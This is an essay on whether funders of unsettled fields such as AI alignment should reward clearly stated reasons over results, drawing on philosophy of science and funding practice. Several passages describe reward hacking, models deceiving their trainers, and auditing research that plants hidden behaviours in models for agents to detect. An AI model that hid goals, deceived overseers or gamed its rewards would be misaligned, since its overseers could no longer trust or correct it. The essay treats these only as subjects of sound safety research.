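# Should funders of pre-paradigmatic research reward clearly stated reasons over results?

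## What is pre-paradigmatic research, and what can a funder judge in it?

Pre-paradigmatic research is research in a field whose members do not yet agree on which problems matter, which methods to use or what counts as success. The word comes from the work of Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that a science matures when its practitioners come to share a model of good work, which he called a paradigm. His examples of fields that had not yet done so included the study of light before Newton, electricity before Franklin and heat before Black. Many researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, now apply the word to their own field.

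Pre-paradigmatic research is hard to fund because the field has no accepted standards for judging it. In an established science, a committee can check whether an applicant's past work meets those standards. Without them, the committee can still consider the applicant's work, reputation and explanation of why the problem deserves attention, but the field has no agreed way to weigh them. One proposal is to give the explanation more weight than the results, on the ground that an outsider can examine it without a shared measure of success. How good that proposal is depends on what a field lacks without a paradigm.

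### Kuhn's account

A paradigm starts as a concrete achievement. Kuhn (1962), in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, names Newton's *Opticks*, Lavoisier's *Chemistry* and Franklin's *Electricity* among his examples. Each was impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Students learn the field from such models, and afterwards they seldom disagree about fundamentals. Kuhn called the work they go on to do normal science and compared it to solving puzzles, because the solver expects an answer to exist and knows roughly what it would look like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the model achievement suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them and, most importantly for a funder, serves as the standard for judging proposed solutions.

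Before Newton, students of light had no such standard. One school held that light consisted of particles coming off bodies, another that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third explained it partly by something the eye gave out. Each school emphasized the observations its own theory explained best, and made ad hoc additions to account for the rest or left them for later. Kuhn did not think them bad scientists, but they could take no common beliefs for granted, so every writer "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations", and wrote as much to answer the other schools as to explain nature.

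The history of electricity shows how this stage can end. In the early eighteenth century there were nearly as many theories of electricity as there were important experimenters. Some took attraction and friction as basic and treated repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through things. The fluid theorists had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion, but their theory gave several of them the idea of storing electricity in a bottle. In the early 1740s at least two investigators independently built the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Franklin then explained how the jar worked. His explanation was the best argument for his theory, which became the shared one even though it could not account for why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

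The history of the Leyden jar partly supports both rewarding reasons and rewarding results. Kuhn doubted that anyone exploring at random would have found the jar, so a reason for trying one thing rather than another came first, though it was a shaky one. But the other schools came over mostly because Franklin had solved a puzzle that they also recognised. Kuhn argues more generally that a paradigm gains its status by doing better than its rivals on a few problems that practitioners already regard as acute.

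Once that happens, researchers stop justifying every concept from first principles and write short articles for colleagues who share their assumptions. On this account, researchers in a young field typically explain at length why they are doing what they do. Kuhn argued from cases like these, not from any measure of agreement, and he admitted that labelling a whole transition with one famous name simplifies a messy history. Calling a field pre-paradigmatic is therefore a judgement that people who know the field well can disagree about.

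### Is AI alignment still at this stage?

Writers disagree about whether AI alignment is pre-paradigmatic. The independent researcher John Wentworth (2021) gave the usual case for the label in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He argued that alignment was largely a problem that had not happened yet, on technology that nobody had invented yet, and that researchers lacked even the right way of framing it. Part of this is now out of date, because AI agents exist and people run experiments on them every day. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* makes a more modest case that has held up better. Dovetail works on agent foundations, which is mathematical research on idealised reasoning and decision-making, meant to support alignment. It says the field has no agreed concepts, theories or methods, but does have an agreed cluster of problems in search of a paradigm. In *There is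 no royal road to alignment*, a philosopher of science also tentatively defends the label, but adds that people inside a problem tend to think it unique, and that the history of science may make alignment seem less unusual than it feels.

The case against the label starts in 2016. As *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) tells it, the field began with philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that a very capable AI could end in catastrophe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then turned the worry into five technical problems:

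- harmful side effects;
- reward hacking, in which a system scores well by cheating;
- scalable oversight, or supervising work that people cannot check in full;
- safe exploration;
- robustness when conditions differ from those in training.

In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, calls the subsequent move to empirical work only a partial paradigm shift because he thinks it never produced a defensible research strategy. He also argues that the line between alignment research and capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, has since lost most of its meaning. If he is right, researchers now agree on how to run experiments but not on which experiments count as alignment research.

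Others reject the label for a different reason. They say that alignment aims to build something, and that engineers can work with several paradigms at once because they share a goal and disagree only about means. Ngo's complaint suggests that alignment researchers agree less about their goal than this argument assumes. The state of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, suggests the same. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists among the field's unsettled questions which goals to pursue, how to measure success and how to define interpretability.

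Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person did all the coding, the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 27.8%, and plenty of work in mature sciences also goes unreplicated. Navaie still had reason in 2026 to propose a basic code of evidence for the field, which is stronger evidence that its standards are unsettled.

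The label "pre-paradigmatic" seems to fit some parts of alignment much better than others. Researchers who experiment on current models share methods and, increasingly, tests. Agent foundations and arguments about how to handle systems far more capable than today's look more like optics before Newton.

### Correct, important, or useful to the goal

A funder who asks whether a piece of research succeeded may be asking three questions at once. Is it correct? Is it important, meaning that others in the field will want to know it and build on it? Does it advance the field's goal?

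Few people dispute the main finding about InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022, but researchers disagree about whether the work advanced alignment. OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the training then rewards the kind they prefer. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The work was clearly important, since ChatGPT grew partly out of the same techniques. But Ngo argues that someone who only wanted to make AI more powerful would have done much the same thing. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the method, has defended the work partly by arguing that holding back would have led to faster and more abrupt progress later. The raters' preferences can't settle this disagreement, because it is about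 what would have happened without the work.

Fields differ in which of the three questions they can answer, and when.

| Field | Is it correct? | Is it important? | Does it advance the field's goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof settles it | No accepted measure; mathematicians use their judgement | Hard to tell apart from importance, since the goal is mathematics itself |
| Theoretical physics | Experiment settles it, often decades later | Physicists judge how much the theory would explain | Experiment again, since the goal is a true account of nature |
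| AI alignment before about 2016 | Proof for theorems, argument for the rest | No agreement | A shared worry but no agreed problem, and no advanced system to test on |

Mathematics is not necessarily easy to fund, even though Kuhn dates its first firm paradigms to prehistory. A proof shows only that a theorem is correct, not that it is worth caring about, and anyone can generate true theorems that no mathematician will ever care about.

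Physicists can test their theories against nature, but the tests can take decades to come. Atwood's machine, which gave the first unequivocal demonstration of Newton's second law, came almost a century after Newton published it. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930, and experimenters confirmed it in 1956. Kuhn, writing nearly half a century after Einstein's general theory of relativity, could count only three areas in which anyone could compare the theory directly with nature. A grant lasts a few years, so a physics funder often has to decide long before the results are in. Alignment funders before 2016 had a further problem, because they could not have said what question a test would settle.

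### How evaluators tell good work from bad

In an essay on whether AI systems could take over alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. He calls the easiest kind to evaluate "number-go-up" research, in which a crisp quantity either improves or doesn't. Some alignment work is of this kind. For example, Anthropic (2026) had AI agents look for methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, and scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the starting model and a perfect safety score. The best method for deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

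The next category is normal science, a term Carlsmith borrows from Kuhn and uses more loosely. Evaluators here ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was useful, whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts, and whether the mathematics is right. People have answered these questions well in physics and biology, which Carlsmith credits to experiments that keep correcting the researchers and to formal methods such as proof. He includes mathematics in this category because its methods of checking are so strong.

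That leaves conceptual research, which can't be evaluated mainly by experiment or proof, so evaluators have to think, argue and come to a view. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism, where he thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching consensus and making clear progress. He also includes some alignment work, such as early proposals for having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, or a company's overall plan for making advanced AI safe. What counts as conceptual can change. For example, arguments about AI systems that deceive their trainers were conceptual until models became capable enough for researchers to test those arguments.

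Carlsmith calls this picture rough and highly simplified, and he bases his ranking on a general impression of intellectual history. The picture also works better for correctness than for the other two questions. Checking the proof of a theorem in agent foundations is normal science, but judging what the theorem does for real AI systems is conceptual research. Carlsmith notes that theoretical physics likewise becomes more conceptual when a theory makes no testable prediction. Even Anthropic's number doesn't show whether a good score on today's tests will matter for much stronger models. And Carlsmith is mostly concerned with judging completed research, whereas a funder has to decide before the research is done.

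### What happens to a grant application

Most large public funders follow roughly the same steps. The funder publishes a call with its criteria, typically the significance of the question, the quality of the plan and the ability of the team. The applicant sends a proposal with a budget and a list of past work. Several specialists score it against the criteria, usually on a numerical scale, and write comments. A panel then discusses the proposals, often only the better-scored ones, and agrees on final scores. Staff rank the proposals and fund them in order until the money runs out, sometimes skipping one to balance the portfolio. Private funders may do all of this with a handful of people. Wentworth says his applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker that supports alignment research, took about a day to write, followed by a month's wait. One of the fund's managers, in Wentworth's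 paraphrase, said that successful applicants usually have one of three things: an application that shows they understand the problem and have a real strategy, public writing that shows the same, or a reference from someone the managers trust.

A reference tells the managers about a person. The other two routes depend on reasons that the applicant has written down.

### What counts as a stated motivation

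A stated motivation is the written case for working on one question rather than another. It gives the goal, the obstacle to reaching it, why this problem bears on the obstacle, and what would show that the choice was wrong. Each part has to be legible, meaning that an evaluator who had no hand in the work can understand and check it. Wentworth asks alignment applicants for much of this. He wants them to explain which problems are central and why, which tools look promising, and what success would look like, and he wants theorists to sketch possible empirical tests. He guesses that a large majority of people who can clearly say what the most important problems are and how they will solve them get paid, though he stresses that he does not speak for the fund.

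Reviewers can mistake several things in a proposal for a stated motivation. The most common is fluent prose. Wentworth recalls that his undergraduate teachers explicitly taught students to make up stories about how their research would help the world, and such stories can read very smoothly. A clumsy writer can still supply all four parts of a motivation. Enthusiasm is a sign that the applicant will work hard, on this project or another. Feasibility is whether the team can finish the work with the time and money it asks for, and a feasible project may have no point. Track record is past results used as evidence about future ones.

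Clearly stated reasons are hardest to keep separate from a correct theory of impact, meaning a true account of the steps by which the research would lead to some benefit. A researcher can have a correct theory without writing it down, or write out all four parts carefully and get the third wrong. Writing out every part makes a mistake easier to find but doesn't prevent it. Wentworth also warns that justifying a strategy after choosing it doesn't make the strategy any better. Reviewers see the justification but rarely see how the applicant chose the strategy.

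### The same project, described twice

Suppose a team wants to study how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Take the claim that some digit of pi, so far out that nobody has computed it, is a 7. One chance in ten seems a sensible estimate. Ordinary probability theory does not allow it, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and every logical falsehood a probability of 0, and the claim is one or the other. Nor could a computer simply obey the rule, since no program can assign consistent probabilities to all the statements of arithmetic while giving every theorem a probability of 1. Here is an invented proposal that relies on praise:

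> An expert team will develop a new, rigorous framework for reasoning about unproved statements, a deep open question in mathematics and AI. The results will help people develop advanced AI safely.

And here is the same project with every part of a stated motivation:

> Developers of AI agents want to know, before release, how likely an agent is to break a given rule. They have the whole program, but working out everything that follows from it would take too long. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who has already worked out every logical consequence, and the best known alternative guarantees sensible probabilities only as computing time grows without limit. Unproved mathematical statements are the simplest case of this problem, since all the facts are given and only the calculation is missing. The team will look for a method with guarantees after a fixed amount of computing.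 In the first year it will take 1,000 short programs, use a hundredth of the full computation to estimate how likely each is to print 1, and then run them all. If the estimates do no better than the plain frequency of 1s among similar programs, the method has failed. If developers turn out to be unsure about what users will type rather than what the program implies, the team has chosen the wrong problem.

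Reviewers can check almost nothing in the praise version, and a weak team could submit the same three sentences as a strong one. Reviewers can confirm that the topic exists and look up the team's publications, but those bear only loosely on "world-class" and are a matter of track record anyway. "Transformative" doesn't identify any step between the mathematics and the AI that a reviewer could dispute.

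A reviewer can assess the longer version. The goal is a claim about what developers want, which developers can confirm or deny. The obstacle consists of two statements about probability theory that a specialist could verify in an afternoon. Nobody can look up the link between the problem and the obstacle, but a reviewer can dispute it. For example, a neural network with billions of parameters may be so unlike a short program that a method for one teaches nothing about the other. A reviewer who believes that should mark the proposal down, and can say exactly where it goes wrong. The last two sentences describe different ways the project could fail. The test on 1,000 programs could show that the method does not work, while the point about what users type could show that the problem was a poor choice even if the method works.

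The longer version still gives no hint of why this team expects a guarantee after a fixed amount of computing, when the best known method has one only in the limit of unlimited computing. A reviewer could reasonably score its reasons high and its feasibility low.

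## Why might reasons deserve more weight than results?

A funder might receive two applications on the same day, one with carefully argued reasons and few results behind it, the other with a long list of papers and three sentences of praise for the project. In a settled science most reviewers would pick the long list of papers. The argument for picking the careful reasons in a pre-paradigmatic field has four premises:

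1. In such a field, nobody can score results reliably.
2. Well-reasoned problem choice goes with eventual value, so researchers who choose their problems for good reasons tend to produce more valuable work.
3. Evaluators can judge the reasons better than they can judge the results.
4. Rewarding clear reasons does not destroy the link between clear reasons and valuable work.

If all four premises are true, the funder should give clearly stated reasons more weight than results, though results can still count. The argument depends mostly on how reliably evaluators can judge reasons compared with results. If they judge reasons even less reliably, unreliable results don't support favouring reasons. The argument includes the last premise because applicants learn what a funder pays for.

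### What would show a premise false

To test whether results are hard to score, someone could ask several specialists to score the same finished papers separately, and ask again ten years later. If the specialists agree with one another and their early scores match the late ones, the field can score results. To test whether good reasons correlate with eventual value, someone could have judges who don't know the outcomes score the reasons in old proposals, then compare the scores with what the work turned out to be worth.

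To show that evaluators judge reasons better than results, a study would need the same judges to score both for the same projects. The scores for reasons would then have to match the projects' later value more closely than the scores for results do. Agreement among the judges isn't enough, because they may just share a taste. To test whether rewarding reasons weakens their link to good research, a study could compare proposals from before and after a funder announces that it scores reasons. If the scores rise but the research doesn't improve, applicants have only learned to present their reasons better.

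Three of these tests need a measure of later value, which a pre-paradigmatic field is supposed to lack. A tester can wait twenty years and rely on specialists' opinions then, or use a field that was unsettled when researchers submitted the proposals but has since settled. Evidence from mature fields is much easier to get but applies less directly.

### Choosing before the results are in

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated the choice of research projects as a spending problem. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, argues that Peirce's 1879 note on the subject was the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. Peirce started from the fact that hypotheses are plentiful and testing them is expensive. In notes published online by Textlog as *§23. Economy of Research* (2004), he imagined a fixed fund of money, time and energy. Each further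 bit of precision on a question adds less value than the last and costs more, so every study reaches a point where it is no longer worth continuing. Peirce concluded that the funder should start with the most rewarding study, continue until it is no more rewarding than starting another, then run both at rates that keep them equally rewarding, adding further studies in the same way.

Peirce also held that knowledge is more valuable the more trouble it saves in getting other knowledge. An applicant who explains why a problem bears on a larger obstacle is estimating how much trouble solving it would save. Peirce's rule therefore supports using reasons to decide whether to start a study, but deciding whether to continue one also requires results, because without them a funder can't tell when the study has stopped being useful.

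Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, a survey of philosophical work on what makes research worth pursuing, gives the modern version of the rule:

PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R)

The worth of pursuing a research project is its expected epistemic gain minus its cost. The expected gain is the sum of each possible outcome's value for knowledge multiplied by its probability. Fischer doubts that anyone can estimate these numbers for foundational research, although the formula still works for easy comparisons, such as two projects with equal gains and different costs. Occasionally a good argument makes the probabilities unnecessary. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) cite the search for the Higgs boson. From the 1980s on, physicists argued that the Large Hadron Collider would teach them a great deal whether or not they found the particle, and reviewers could check that reasoning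 before anyone had built the machine.

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed a scale of values for comparing whole scientific fields that had only government funding in common (Weinberg 1964, *Criteria for scientific choice*, first published in 1963). Bromley (2003), in *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?*, summarises it as two internal questions, whether a field was ready for exploitation and whether its scientists were competent, and three external ones, about its merit for technology, for neighbouring sciences and for society. Weinberg gave the external questions more weight, according to *Criteria for scientific choice I II*, a set of reading notes on his essays. He gave high-energy physics a poor grade even though he thought its people were the best and its supply of interesting work endless. He argued that it shed little light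 on other sciences and used up too much talent.

Unlike the argument so far, Weinberg's treatment of the behavioural sciences doesn't favour reasons over results. He thought the researchers were able and their subject was relevant to every part of human life, but he doubted that they saw how to attack their important problems, and he was glad that the sums involved were tiny. He thought they lacked a fruitful starting point that everyone accepted. This nearly describes a pre-paradigmatic field, and he advised keeping its budget small however good the external reasons for funding it were.

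Weinberg's forecasts are a small test of how far clear reasons can be trusted. He gave molecular biology an A+ for scientific merit, which looks right. He also rated nuclear energy very highly, because he believed that within ten or fifteen years engineers could develop reactors able to run on the uranium and thorium in the earth's crust for millions of years. Several governments spent heavily on such reactors, and six decades later they supply almost none of the world's electricity. Weinberg ran a nuclear laboratory, so he was an expert and an interested party, and his reasons were misleading even though they were clear enough for anyone to inspect.

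Bromley, a physicist who advised President George H. W. Bush on science, found surveys of scientific fields less useful in the White House than he had as a working physicist. Enthusiasts for each field wrote them and made everything in it sound worthy of more money. His remedy was to score each field from 1 to 10 on fixed questions and add up the scores. Reasons help a funder only when reviewers can tell the better ones from the worse, which they can't do when every proposal is equally persuasive.

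### Working on an idea without believing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. Scientists often have good reason to pursue a theory that deserves less belief than its rivals, because a new theory needs work before it can compete. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, most research favoured acid as the cause, but the idea was well worth testing. Funders decide what people should work on, so a shortage of supporting results doesn't rule a project out.

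Laudan's own test for pursuit was nonetheless based on results. He thought it always rational to pursue the line of research that was solving problems fastest, even if an older rival had solved more in total. He used this test to explain why chemists could reasonably take up John Dalton's atomic theory. The rival theory of elective affinities, which held that elements combine more readily with some substances than with others, had a century of support. But Dalton's prediction that substances combine in fixed ratios gave chemists an active programme of measuring atomic weights.

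The test works badly for new ideas, which have no rate to measure until somebody starts working on them. Fischer also points out that a past rate may not continue. The rate depends on the period chosen, and Laudan gave no rule for choosing it. Particle physicists have found no new fundamental particle since the Higgs boson in 2012, so their recent rate is low, but their rate over the whole twentieth century is very high. The rate also depends on how many people are working. Duerr and Fischer give the example of general relativity, which stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, while most physicists worked on other things, and then revived. A funder who relied on the test would be reasoning in a circle, because funding partly determines the rate. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, raised further objections with cognitive science, then a young field,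 in mind. The most serious difficulty is that counting solved problems requires agreement on which problems matter, which a pre-paradigmatic field lacks.

Later philosophers looked for signs of promise that don't depend on a track record. Laurie Anne Whitt argued in 1992 that a good analogy is one such sign. Ernest Rutherford modelled the hydrogen atom on the solar system, which physicists understood well, so they could see from the comparison which quantities to work out next. Will Fleisher (2022) calls considerations like this inquisitive reasons, meaning reasons to investigate an idea that aren't evidence that it is true. Being easy to test is another example. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) adds that a funder can't get the same effect by applying the usual standards less strictly, because they would still favour the best-established theory. Duerr and Fischer strictly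 separate promise from evidence of truth, whereas Richard Dawid does not in his defence of string theory.

A specialist can check an analogy or a test plan that an applicant writes down, which gives some support to the idea that evaluators can judge reasons. There is less support for a link between good reasons and eventual value. Philosophers mostly illustrate promise with ideas that succeeded, such as Copernican astronomy, continental drift and Dalton's atoms, and nobody has counted the good analogies that failed.

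Particle physics offers at least one warning against relying on clearly stated reasons. For decades, many physicists argued that the Higgs boson's mass would require suspiciously fine adjustment unless new phenomena appeared at energies not far above it. Their reasoning was mathematical, public and widely shared, and it helped motivate experiments, which have not found such phenomena.

Jamie Shaw (2022) denies that anyone can predict which foundational research will succeed. His equivalence principle treats all such proposals as equally likely to succeed, which makes choosing among them a matter of taste. He relies on studies in which reviewers' scores had some predictive power for up to five years and none beyond that. He exempts urgent work such as vaccines. Fischer replies that foundational research has deadlines too, because a field that waits too long loses the people who know how to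 do it. This answers Shaw's point about urgency but not his evidence about forecasting. Fischer also suggests, more persuasively, that how well we can predict success depends on whether the research answers a clearly stated need. If so, writing the need down may itself make a project easier to judge.

### How much weight?

A small model shows how the premises fit together. Suppose each project has a true value V, which nobody knows when the funder decides. Set the scale so that V has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across all applicants. The funder has two readings of V, one from the applicant's results and one from the stated reasons. Each reading is V plus an error, and the two errors are independent. Call the variance of the error the noise, and write A for the noise in results and B for the noise in reasons. If V and the errors follow bell curves, the best estimate of V multiplies each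 reading by a weight and adds them:

weight on results = (1/A) ÷ (1 + 1/A + 1/B)

weight on reasons = (1/B) ÷ (1 + 1/A + 1/B)

Each weight is in proportion to 1 divided by that reading's noise. The extra 1 represents what the funder knew before reading anything, namely that most projects are close to average, and it pulls the estimate towards 0 when both readings are poor. Here are three invented cases:

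| Case | Noise in results | Noise in reasons | Weight on results | Weight on reasons | Correlation of estimate with V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled field | 0.5 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Pre-paradigmatic field | 4 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| The same field after applicants polish their reasons | 4 | 8 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

If one applicant scores 2 on results and 0 on reasons, and another scores the reverse, the estimates in the settled field are 1.14 for the first and 0.29 for the second. In the pre-paradigmatic field they are 0.29 and 0.57, so the funder should back the applicant with reasons. If applicants polish their reasons, the estimates become 0.36 and 0.18, which puts the applicant with results ahead again, although results are as poor a signal as before.

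The premises are claims about how noisy results and reasons are. Results are noisy because past work is hard to score and the next project may differ from the last. Reasons are noisy because good reasons don't always lead to valuable work and reviewers make mistakes in reading them. Even reviewers who read every proposal perfectly would get a noisy signal if good reasons often led to work of little value. People who study peer review usually report correlations, and a reading with noise N correlates with V at 1/√(1 + N). Noise of 2 is therefore a correlation of 0.58, noise of 4 is 0.45 and noise of 8 is 0.33.

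A funder that doesn't notice the polish does worse than the table shows. If it keeps the old weights of 0.14 and 0.29 after the noise in reasons has risen to 8, its estimates correlate with V at only 0.45, the same as if it ignored the reasons and ranked everyone on results.

The two errors may also be correlated. A reviewer who admires an applicant's laboratory may read both the papers and the proposal generously, and a fashion in the field may inflate both at once. Let C be the covariance of the errors, which measures how far they move together. The weights on results and reasons are then in the ratio (B − C) to (A − C). In the pre-paradigmatic case, with A = 4 and B = 2, the ratio is 1 to 2 when C is 0. At C = 1 it becomes 1 to 3, and the weights are 0.09 and 0.27. At C = 2 the results get no weight, because they add no information about V beyond what the reasons provide. Above 2 their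 weight is negative, so a strong record counts slightly against an applicant because it suggests that reputation has inflated both readings.

If results and reasons share some of the same error, the noisier of the two deserves less weight than it would if their errors were independent, and after applicants polish their reasons, the reasons would be the noisier signal. A funder who treats strong results and strong reasons as independent evidence will also be too confident.

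### Progress that shows only in hindsight

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who tried to improve on Kuhn, would have told the funder to look at progress. He judged whole research programmes, each with a core of ideas that its members refuse to give up and a belt of assumptions they adjust to protect it. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures. How eloquently its members stated their reasons at the outset makes no difference to this judgment.

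Results can take a very long time to show whether an idea was worth pursuing. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Better measurements went against him for most of a century, with chlorine at about 35.5 the standard counterexample, until the discovery of isotopes explained the discrepancy. Lakatos, who used this case himself, accepted that a degenerating programme can recover and can often be judged only in hindsight. He nevertheless wrote that research foundations should refuse money to people who persist with one. Paul Feyerabend, his friend and critic, pointed out that if a programme may recover after any delay, Lakatos can't say when to stop funding it.

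For a first grant, then, the test usually comes too late, but some of what Lakatos cared about is available at the start. He thought good programmes come with a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out set of hints about what to do next and how to handle the expected difficulties. An applicant can put such a plan in writing. Duerr and Fischer think a positive heuristic makes an idea easier to pursue, and their main example is Newtonian astronomy, whose heuristic led to ever more refined models of the solar system.

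Lakatos's objection is much stronger when a grant comes up for renewal. A successful surprising prediction can impress people who share no paradigm, as Franklin's account of the Leyden jar won over rival schools of electricians. So even in an unsettled field, results probably become less noisy as a project goes on, and the case for preferring reasons weakens with each renewal.

### Knowledge that resists writing

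The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. If scientists sense good problems in a similar way, a written case leaves out the best part of their judgment, and a funder who scores written cases favours scientists who explain themselves well over those who are better at spotting good problems.

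Polanyi thought that seeing a problem at all meant sensing something hidden before one could say what it was. He would therefore have rejected the reply that tacit skill mostly concerns how to do the work, while a stated motivation concerns why the problem matters. A better reply comes from his essay *The Republic of Science* (1962), which describes scientists judging work in fields that overlap with their own. Reviewers also have tacit knowledge, and they can use it to judge a proposal. Duerr and Fischer want expert, impartial evaluators and concede that no fixed rules can replace their judgement. They also allow that two competent evaluators may rationally disagree, so some noise in judging reasons would remain even with ideal reviewers.

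Holden Karnofsky, then head of the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compared philanthropy to venture capital in *Hits-based giving* (2016), where a few huge successes pay for many failures. His examples of past hits included the early research on the contraceptive pill, funded by the heiress Katharine McCormick. He did not expect to be able to justify every grant fully in writing. He feared that staff, anticipating the public write-up, would avoid grants whose case was complex and rested on diffuse information that is hard to summarise. Issues that are easy to explain to outsiders also tend to have broad appeal already, so a funder who needed easy explanations would miss neglected ones.

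Part of this is compatible with the four premises. Karnofsky was writing about what a funder can explain to the public, whereas an applicant only has to convince an evaluator who knows the subject. Expecting most grants to fail also supports the claim that results are hard to read, because one failure is weak evidence about whether the choice was good. But his worry suggests that reasons are noisiest for strange, neglected ideas, where a hits-based funder expects to find the few enormous successes. The model instead assumes the same noise for everyone and a bell curve without such extremes, so a funder who relied on it would tend to pass over some of the applicants Karnofsky most wanted to reach.

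### Should alignment auditing adopt a metric?

A field could also improve how it measures results instead of turning to reasons. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed this for alignment auditing, which checks AI models for hidden goals and bad behaviour. Marks complained that alignment researchers couldn't say what they were trying to do or tell whether it was working. As a result, Marks argued, newcomers didn't know what to work on, nobody could tell which lines of research were succeeding, and a few prominent people set the direction.

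His remedy was a success metric. Researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model, then have an AI agent look for it many times, with and without a given tool, to measure how much the tool raises the agent's success rate. Auditing researchers would build tools that raise this rate. In a first trial, the most useful tools were methods for reading the model's internal workings and a flexible search through its training data.

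Ngo objected that great science produces new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. He argued that turning physics into a contest over numbers after Galileo would have prevented most of the later progress, because nobody would have known which numbers mattered. He also argued that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", since they lead people astray, and that confusion about what to work on is healthy in a confusing field. Marks agreed about bad metrics but replied that Ngo had given no reason to think this one was bad. He added that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, as the atomic physicists did in 1945.

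Two other researchers raised more practical doubts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worried that the test models would differ too much from the cases he feared most, partly because current models are bad at concealing secret aims. Fabien Roger of Anthropic expected a given tool to either succeed almost always or fail almost always on a particular model, so small gains in the average would mean little. He thought most of the value lay in building good test models. Marks estimated that the first test model had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and guessed that he could now build another in 1.5 to 3 months.

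The claim that nobody can score results is becoming weaker in some areas of alignment. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. They also built an agent that can audit the models with different sets of tools. Public benchmarks could already measure other failures, including deception and flattery of users, according to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study of ten kinds of failure by Chen, Wen and Kirchner.

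How much weaker the case for reasons becomes depends on what the score tracks. Marks himself warned that tools might work on planted behaviours and fail on problems that arise naturally in training. In the model, noise in results comes partly from chance in the test and partly from the gap between the test and real value. More test models and more runs reduce only the first part. If chance contributes 1 and the gap contributes 3, the total noise is 4, and endless testing lowers it only to 3, which is still more than the 2 for reasons. If better test models closed most of the gap, auditing would look like the settled field in the table, and a funder should weigh results more heavily.

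Ngo would rely on great researchers' own judgement of their work, and Marks would rely on an auditing agent's success rate. Neither was arguing for panels that score written motivations. But when Ngo attacked the success rate as a metric, Marks asked for specific arguments about whether it was the right thing to measure. Measuring the success rate could not settle that question, so the case for adopting it had to rest on reasons.

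## How do funders of theoretical physics judge work that experiments cannot yet test?

Theoretical physicists, unlike alignment researchers, mostly agree on what would show whether a theory is right, but testing some theories would take a machine that nobody knows how to build. Funders have to judge those theories on some other basis.

The US Department of Energy (DOE), the largest funder of American particle physics, publishes its rules in the DOE Office of Science's *FY 2026 Continuation of Solicitation* (2025). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) replaced its physics rules in August 2026 with *MPS Physics Research Programs* (2026). In the UK, the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), funds particle theory in one round every four years. UKRI's *Particle Physics Theory Consolidated Grants 2025* set the terms for grants running from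 October 2026 to September 2030. The Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), a private foundation, funds questions that agencies tend to pass over, and its *FAQs* explain how it chooses.

| Funder | Questions about the reasons | Questions about the applicant's past | Order or weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE Office of Science | How might the results change the direction of the field? How likely are valuable results? Does the work fit published priorities? | How well qualified is the team? For renewals only, how has it performed? | Five criteria in descending order: merit, method, people and resources, budget, data plan |
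| NSF | Could the work advance knowledge? Could it benefit society? | For renewals of long-running projects, which milestones has the team met? | Two criteria, no weights |
| UKRI | Is the work important and timely? Could it advance understanding? | Which past contributions show that the team can do this work? | Five areas, no weights: vision, approach, team, ethics, resources |
| FQxI | Is the question topical, foundational and unconventional? How likely is success, and how much would it matter? | Is the lead researcher qualified for this topic? | Relevance, then expected impact per dollar, no weights within them |

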